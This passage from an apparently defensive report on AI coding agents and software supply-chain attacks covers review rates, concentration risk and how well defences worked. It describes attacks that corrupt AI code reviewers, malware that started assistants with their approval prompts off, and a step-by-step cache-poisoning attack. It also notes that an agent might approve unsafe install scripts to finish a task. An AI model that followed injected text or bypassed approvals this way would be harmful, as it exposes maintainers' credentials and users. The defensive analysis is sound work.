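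Reviewing an AI-written change may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

It is less clear that people review agents' work less often than other people's. Duma and colleagues found that 28.9% of agents' pull requests received no review, compared with 34.5% of people's in the same repositories. Across a larger set of repositories, 61% of agents' pull requests received no review, but the study had no human comparison for that set.

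Many of these reviews came only from AI tools. People's pull requests and agents' pull requests received reviews that involved a person at similar rates, 31% and 30%. However, about 26% of human reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failing test may not have checked the code for security flaws.

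*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed a different set of repositories over time. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen close to the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%. Developers may have trusted agents too much at first and then become more careful.

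By contrast, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review in open-source projects for AI research generally fell as signs of AI automation increased. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time and commented on it less.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as independent review. For 40.1% of the agent pull requests in Agarwal and colleagues' data, the only person who examined the request was the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than people's work does. If not, it gets less. The developer did not write the code, but may want it merged and may already trust the agent.

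Some projects have decided they cannot handle the volume. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for. The web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers, and OpenAI's Codex repository takes no outside code. These policies are good evidence that maintainers feel overloaded, but none of the studies measured whether overloaded reviewers let more security flaws into releases.

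### Why the comparisons are uncertain

Developers may give agents mostly small, well-defined changes and do the difficult work themselves, which would make agents look safer than they are. AI tools could also look less safe than they are, because they attract beginners, who might leave a password in the code with or without an assistant. GitGuardian reports that 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year.

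The type of project matters too. Kraishan's human pull requests came from 810 repositories, while the agents' came from up to 2,807. All the repositories had more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so they were fairly popular. GitGuardian's figures include everything from company projects to abandoned experiments.

Researchers can also mislabel a commit's author. GitGuardian identifies AI-assisted commits by known bot accounts or by a line that names the tool as a co-author. If a developer deletes that line or pastes code from a chatbot, GitGuardian counts the commit as human. These errors make AI-assisted and human commits look more alike than they are. The bots in AIDev's human sample cause a similar problem.

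The agents also differ greatly from one another. Kraishan reports that projects reversed 6.1% of Codex's pull requests within 90 days of merging, compared with 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. An average for "AI-written code" therefore depends heavily on which agents are in the sample.

Figures without a comparison group are even harder to interpret. Jha and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications built mainly by AI. The audit didn't include similar applications built by people, so it can't show that AI made the AI-built ones less secure.

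### Which findings apply to current models?

The AIDev findings cover agents from early 2025. Claude Code wrote only 459 of the 33,596 agent pull requests, or 1.4%, but was the most widely used agent in the JetBrains survey a year later. The results for build files and dependencies may therefore be weak evidence about the tools most developers now use.

The newer agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested never refused to install a vulnerable version, so the problem has probably not disappeared. But the project's own files specified those versions, so the result does not show that the agents would choose them on their own.

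Claude Code's commits leaked secrets at the same rate as human commits in December 2025, the date of the most recent comparison. GitGuardian's claim that they leak twice as much was therefore out of date when it was published in 2026. The growth in volume is well documented for 2026, but the evidence on review ends in the early months of the year. No proper comparison has tested the claim about insecure workflows, for either old or current models.

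### Shared reliance on a few assistants

Many projects now rely on the same few assistants, so a fault in one assistant can affect many projects at once, even if the average AI-written change is no worse than a human one. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Codex were the dominant agents in the JetBrains survey.

Build pipelines still make limited use of coding agents. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched about 196,000 active repositories in October 2026 and found that 4,598 of them, or 2.3%, had workflows set up for a coding agent. Among repositories less than a year old, 7.9% had used such a workflow at some point, compared with 2.6% of older ones. These figures are probably too low, because the search could miss agents started through another component.

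Many of these workflows use an action supplied by the agent's vendor. Only 24% of the vendor actions were pinned to an exact commit in workflows that an issue or comment could start. An attacker who took over an unpinned action could change the code that those workflows ran, as happened with tj-actions/changed-files. Only 19% of the workflows specified permissions for the job's token. The rest used the repository's default, which at Nx included write access.

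Changes to agent workflows already spread across groups of related projects. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 32 repositories for R programming packages stopped using agent workflows on the same day in September 2026. Another 33 repositories belonging to Pulumi, which makes cloud management tools, removed their Copilot set-up files together. These changes were harmless, but a bad template or a compromised account could spread a dangerous workflow just as widely.

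Projects that share no code can also contain the same mistakes if they use the same model. Even using different vendors does not guarantee different errors, because Churilov found the same invented package names across several companies' models. AI tools were also the only reviewers of 41% of the agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues compared with human ones. A reviewing model may miss a flaw if it has the same weakness as the model that wrote the code.

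Reliance on the same model can also spread improvements. If GitGuardian is right that Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped reduce leaks, that one release affected more than two million public commits a month by December 2025, without developers having to change their habits.

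## Which defences would have stopped these attacks, and at what cost?

None of the common defences would have stopped all the main attacks. The tampered Nx and Cline packages were the easiest to stop, and any one of five measures would have been enough for each. No defence in the table below would have fully stopped the settings-file worms or slopsquatting.

"Would stop" means that the attack, as it was carried out, would have failed against a project or user with that defence properly set up. An attacker who expected the defence might have found a way around it.

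| Defence | Nx | Amazon Q | Cline | Cursor marketplace | Settings-file worms | Slopsquatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow token permissions | Would stop | Would stop | No help | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit |
| Trusted publishing with human approval | Would stop | No help | Would stop | No help | Would limit | No help |
| Provenance checks at installation | Would stop | No help | Would stop | Would stop | Would limit | No help |
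| Install scripts off by default | Would stop | No help | Would stop | No help | Would limit | Would limit |
| Sandbox around the development environment | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit |
| Isolating agents that read public text | No help | No help | Would stop | No help | Would limit | No help |
| AI review of contributions | Would limit | Would limit | No help | No help | Would limit | Would limit |
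| Three-day wait for new versions | Would stop | Would limit | Would stop | Would limit | Would limit | Would limit |

The worms are rated "would limit" throughout because they spread through both packages and repositories, and most defences cover only one route. The two publishing measures are rated "no help" against slopsquatting because the attacker owns the package and can publish it properly, with genuine provenance.

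The provenance mark for Cursor is hypothetical because it assumes an editor that compares each copy of the extension with a signed record from Anthropic. Such an editor would have rejected the attacker's altered copies of the genuine extension.

### Narrow permissions

At Nx, a read-only repository token could not have created the branch from which the attacker stole the npm token. At AWS, the build service held a token that could change the main branch, but testing a stranger's pull request did not require that permission. Narrowing a token takes little work beyond finding out which permissions each job needs.

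Scanners can find many of the jobs with excessive permissions, but a project may need more than one. Fares and colleagues ran nine scanners on 2,722 workflows and found that none covered all ten common kinds of weakness. Scanners that looked for the same weakness also differed considerably in accuracy.

Narrow permissions would not have stopped the attack on Cline, because its issue bot already had a token that could not change the code. The attacker reached the release job through the shared cache instead. An attack on TanStack, which makes popular JavaScript libraries, used the same route.

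### Valid provenance on malicious TanStack packages

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, without stealing an npm token. Linsley's *Postmortem: TanStack npm supply-chain compromise* (2026) describes the attack:

1. The attacker opened a pull request. A workflow that measured the size of the finished code used pull_request_target and built the contributor's version, which ran the attacker's code.
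2. That code saved malicious files in the shared cache, under the name that the release workflow would look for. The attacker then emptied the pull request and closed it.
3. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change. This started the release workflow, which loaded the malicious files.
4. The malware read the workflow's short-lived publishing credential from the build machine's memory and used it to send packages straight to npm.

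TanStack's own publishing step never ran, because the malware had broken the tests. Whoever wrote the size-measuring workflow had tried to limit the risk by giving the job a read-only token, but GitHub saved cache files with a separate internal credential that the read-only setting did not control.

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations, according to GDS K S in *TanStack shipped a postmortem for the 42-package npm compromise*. The attestations were accurate because the packages came from TanStack's real pipeline. A provenance check would have caught only an attacker who published from elsewhere with a stolen token, as happened at Nx and Cline.

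Other attackers have also published malicious packages with valid provenance. On June 1, someone used a compromised maintainer's account to publish more than 30 Red Hat packages containing the Miasma worm. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches. The attacker never touched the protected main branch, yet npm's trusted publishing accepted the packages and their provenance was valid. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance.

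TanStack's experience also casts doubt on one of Nx's fixes. Nx now requires a maintainer's approval before any outsider's workflow runs, but Linsley reports that pull_request_target jobs bypassed GitHub's approval step for new contributors. The new rule might therefore not have stopped the pull request that started the Nx attack.

### What human approval adds

Linsley identifies the lack of review for individual releases as the main gap. Once TanStack had set up trusted publishing, any code running in the release workflow could obtain a credential and publish. Staged publishing, which npm introduced that month, fills this gap. A maintainer who saw 84 unexpected versions would have had good reason to refuse them.

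Approval would not have stopped the Amazon Q attack, because AWS was expecting to release a new version and only its contents were wrong. An approver could have noticed the problem only by inspecting the finished extension.

This defence requires someone to be available for every release, which is a small burden for a project that publishes monthly but a large one for a project that publishes nightly.

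Separate nightly releases also gave projects a reason to keep old tokens, because npm allowed only one trusted publishing configuration per package until September 2026. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledges that some maintainers kept a long-lived token for releases that the single configuration could not cover. That may be why Cline still had one. The marks in the table assume that maintainers have turned off such tokens.

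### The npm naming flaw

Trusted publishing also requires npm to recognise the right repository. In October 2026, Bloom Security reported that more than 1,500 npm packages trusted a repository name that anyone could claim.

GitHub gives each repository a permanent number, but npm initially recorded only the repository's name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, someone else could create one with the old name and publish the package from it. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that this worked only if the maintainer had set up trusted publishing but never used it, because npm recorded the number after the first release made through it.

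Bloom Security carried out the whole attack on a package of its own. According to Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, the resulting release had a valid provenance attestation. The exposed packages had just over a million downloads a month between them, an average of several hundred each, so most were obscure. Nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

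Bloom Security reported the problem on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce the fix until October 2. GitHub already knew about this kind of weakness. In April, GitHub (2026) had announced that it would add permanent numbers to the credentials that workflows use to log in to cloud services, so that a new owner of an old name could not get in.

On npm, a new trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes a version with it. Maintainers therefore have to set it up shortly before a release, which is a small inconvenience. npm also rejects publishing credentials from workflows started by a comment on an issue, so an AI bot that answers such comments can no longer publish this way.

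### Install scripts

With its default settings, npm 12 would have skipped the install scripts in the tampered Nx and Cline packages. Those settings also block dependencies stored on GitHub, so they would have stopped the TanStack malware, which arrived through an extra dependency stored there.

Turning install scripts off by default does not protect against packages that a project has already approved. If a developer had allowed Nx's install scripts for a legitimate reason, the malicious one would have run too. Gooding (2026) points out in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that npm's approval tool lists the command each script runs, but not which files the script reads or whether it contacts the internet.

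The change also breaks some legitimate packages. By default, npm skips the script, prints a warning and reports a successful installation. If the script was supposed to compile part of the package, the program fails later, when it tries to load the missing part. Gooding lists popular tools for image processing, databases and browser testing that need approval. A coding agent that hits this error might simply approve the script to complete its task.

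Attackers can respond by moving their code into the body of the package. They would lose victims who install the package without using it, but would still reach many others.

### Sandboxes and approval prompts

A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. It would have limited the damage in every attack in the table but prevented none of them, because it acts only after the malicious code has started. It has to enclose the whole development environment, including the editor's extensions, because malware can easily bypass a safeguard inside the assistant. The Nx malware did so by starting assistants itself with their approval prompts turned off.

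Approval prompts work only if users read them, and users tire of doing so. According to Zorz, Bloom Security estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. If each installation needed approval, the developer would answer about 16 prompts every working day for installations alone, and few people would investigate each one.

Vendors have made the prompts easy to turn off. Since February 2026, Copilot users in VS Code have been able to approve everything in advance with one chat command. GitHub (2026) suggests combining this with a terminal sandbox. Replacing the prompts with a sandbox is reasonable if the sandbox is strict, since it applies the same limits to every command, however many the agent runs. But an agent often needs internet access and some credentials to do its work, and an attacker can use each exception made to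 allow them.

### Agents that read public text

An agent that reads strangers' text is safest when it has no secrets and no way to affect a release. Cline had partly done this, since its issue bot could not read the publishing tokens. The "would stop" rating applies only if the agent is also isolated from the cache.

GitHub's June 2026 restriction on the cache now enforces that part. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a small number of workflows run more slowly because they can no longer save their own files to the cache.

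Isbarov and colleagues measured how much usefulness other safeguards cost. They tested AI reviewers on five legitimate tasks and nine attacks that had all succeeded without protection:

| Safeguard | Legitimate tasks that still worked (of 5) | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Not leaving the repository token in a settings file | 5 | 6 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
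| Removing Markdown files, including agent instructions, from the fetched code | 4 | 3 |
| The three safeguards above together | 4 | 2 |
| Ignoring contributors who are not on a trusted list | 4 | 0 |
| All four safeguards above together | 3 | 0 |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |

The first safeguard is a one-line change with no downside, and the researchers recommend it even for projects without an AI agent. The trusted list blocked all nine attacks, but only because they all came from people who weren't on it. It also leaves new contributors without an automatic review. Limiting the agent to giving advice stopped it from merging changes, but the attacks still corrupted its reviews.

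The cheap combination stopped seven of the nine attacks but reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed from five to four. With only five tasks, that drop is a rough measure of lost usefulness. Of the two remaining attacks, one persuaded the reviewer to approve a bad change, and the other only increased the model bill.

Hamsen and colleagues describe a safer design for a bot that labels pull requests. One step writes the pull request's title to a file. The model can read only that file, and can write only a one-word category to a second file. An ordinary script then checks that the word is one of three permitted labels, and only the final step receives the token that can apply the label. A stranger who takes control of the model can at most choose the wrong label. The design would not work for a bot that has to write code or answer questions freely.

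### Datadog's automated review

Datadog uses an AI system called BewAIre to examine the nearly 10,000 pull requests it receives each week from staff and outsiders, as well as code added without a pull request. The system gathers information about each change, and a model then classifies the change in two stages as harmless or malicious. Malicious verdicts go to Datadog's security team.

To stop the first command in the hackerbot-claw attack of February 2026, such a system would have had to act within 17 seconds of the pull request opening. BewAIre's alert came 16 seconds after the command ran, and it did not prevent the attacker's second, successful attempt 18 minutes later.

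Detecting a compromise after it happens still helps when the attacker is slow to use the access. At Nx, two days passed between the theft of the npm token and the first malicious release, and at AWS, four days passed between the malicious commit and the release of Amazon Q. An alert in either case would have given the team time to revoke the token or stop the release. Detection is marked "would limit" in the table because somebody would have had to act on the alert.

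BewAIre's method would not have helped Cline, because the attack began with an issue and ended with a package published directly to npm. Attackers can also mislead AI reviewers, so a project should not rely on one as its only check. Datadog pays for a model to read every change and for staff to investigate the alerts, and its account gives no figure for false alarms.

### How long should users wait for a new version?

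A dependency cooldown is a rule that nobody may install a new version until it has been public for a set time. If the registry removes a malicious version before the wait ends, users with the cooldown never receive it. The table applies waits of one, three and seven days to four attacks:

| Attack | How long the malicious version was available | One day | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
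| Nx | About 4 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Cline | About 8 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Cursor marketplace | About 11 hours | Uncertain | Probably avoided | Probably avoided |
| Amazon Q | 31 hours as the newest version, and up to 6 days in all | Not avoided | Uncertain | Avoided |

The Nx figure is for the main packages. Two smaller ones stayed on npm for almost 12 hours, still less than a day.

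The table's result for Cline assumes that the installer skips deprecated versions. Cline only marked the malicious version as deprecated, which warns users but doesn't remove it. Because the cooldown also delays the clean replacement, an installer that simply chose the newest version that was old enough could pick the malicious one a day later, for the same length of time, eight hours.

At Cursor, a cooldown that counts from the publication date would have helped only if the versions the attacker altered were new, since it does not detect changes to the copies. Those versions probably were new, because Anthropic released about 130 versions of Claude Code between June and late October, or roughly one a day. A user with a three-day wait would probably have been on an older version that the attacker had not altered.

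AWS released a clean version of Amazon Q after 31 hours, so with a one-day wait, users could still have received the malicious version for about seven hours. A three-day wait would have worked if the editor could install only the newest version. If it instead installed the newest version that was at least three days old, protection would have depended on when AWS withdrew the malicious one, which it had done by July 23. A seven-day wait would have worked in both cases.

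A broader estimate agrees with these results. InfoQ (2026) cites research in which a seven-day wait would have stopped eight of ten supply-chain attacks.

### The case against waiting

The main drawback of a cooldown is that it also delays security fixes. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw, while users who wait remain exposed. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, therefore waits three days for ordinary updates but proposes security updates immediately. This exemption works only when someone has published a warning about the flaw, so a fix released without a warning is still delayed.

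With that exemption, waiting three to seven days to install updates seems worthwhile for most projects. Delaying an ordinary update by a few days rarely matters, while a single malicious release can expose every credential on a machine. The rule also protects unattended agents, because the package manager enforces it without relying on the agent's judgement.

Another objection is that waiting works only if someone else finds the malware first. If everyone waited a week, there might be no early victims to report it. This is less of a problem for popular registries, because security companies scan new packages and can find malware before anyone falls victim to it. StepSecurity flagged the tampered Cline package after 14 minutes, and outside researchers reported the TanStack packages within about half an hour.

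Even quick detection came too late for some. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, suffered a ransom attack through the TanStack packages. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruder reached only its GitHub environment, not customers' production systems. TanStack was lucky that the malware broke its tests. Linsley thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

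A cooldown gives little protection when malware goes undetected for longer than the waiting period. The malicious Paperclip skills stayed online for about three weeks, and the campaign behind function-color went unnoticed for about two years. Attackers can also write malware that does nothing suspicious for the first week, or register an invented package name long before anyone installs it.

### Cooldowns for editor extensions

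When the Amazon Q attack happened, VS Code had no built-in delay for extension updates. It added one in June 2026, but the default is only two hours. A two-hour delay would have cut the time in which users could automatically receive the malicious update from 31 hours to 29.

The delay does not apply to VS Code's trusted publishers, such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. InfoQ calls this strange, because publishers with many users are the most valuable targets. The exception lets those companies deliver urgent fixes at once, but it also means the delay offers no protection if an attacker steals their credentials.

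Users can now choose a longer delay, but only for automatic updates, not new installations. jsimecek asked for the same setting on Cursor's forum, in *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, and was told that Cursor already had one. Cursor's version lets a team's administrators delay both updates and new installations by a minimum number of hours. It is unclear whether this version was available before the October attack.

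### What is on by default in late 2026

InfoQ (2026) observes that many of GitHub's changes this year altered defaults instead of adding options. This matters because most projects never change their settings. These are the main protections and their gaps:

| Protection | Default in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| npm install scripts | Off in npm 12 | Older versions of npm, and packages already approved |
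| npm staged publishing | Optional | Maintainers must turn it on |
| Malware scan before approval of a staged version | On | Covers only staged versions |
| npm cooldown | Off | Users must set it |
| Cooldown in pnpm, an alternative to npm | 24 hours | Shorter than some attacks |
| Dependabot cooldown | Three days | Does not cover packages that people or agents install themselves |
| Cache writes by jobs that outsiders can start | Blocked for the main branch | Other routes into the release job |
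| Fetching outsiders' code in privileged jobs | Blocked by GitHub's standard component | Other commands, and older fixed versions of the component |
| pull_request_target in public repositories | Due to be blocked from December 2 | Projects can allow it |
| Firewall for build machines | Preview that only records traffic | Does not yet block anything |

Stéphane Robert's blog notes that npm has offered a cooldown since February 2026 but leaves it off by default, while pnpm has had its 24-hour cooldown on by default since April. The Hacker News (2026) lists similar settings in the package managers Yarn and Bun, and an optional cooldown for Ruby packages.

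New defaults do not always reach old projects. Nx's repository token, for example, still had write access. In July 2026, GitHub added its block on fetching outsiders' code to older versions of the standard component, but it warns that workflows pinned to an exact release or commit do not receive the block automatically. TanStack's vulnerable workflow was pinned to an exact release, so it would have kept the old behaviour until someone updated it. Pinning protects a project against a hijacked component, but it also delays security improvements.

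The main assistants still leave much of the work of defence to the user. Anthropic's and OpenAI's GitHub actions exclude outsiders by default. But on developers' own machines, trusting a folder was enough to start a project's MCP servers in all four assistants that Adversa AI tested in May 2026.

npm has also not finished restricting stolen tokens. Since the summer of 2026, tokens that skip the second authentication factor have no longer been able to change an account's settings or create more tokens. They can still publish packages directly, and GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for ending that. Until then, a thief with such a token can still do what the Nx and Cline attackers did, unless the package's maintainers have blocked publishing by token.
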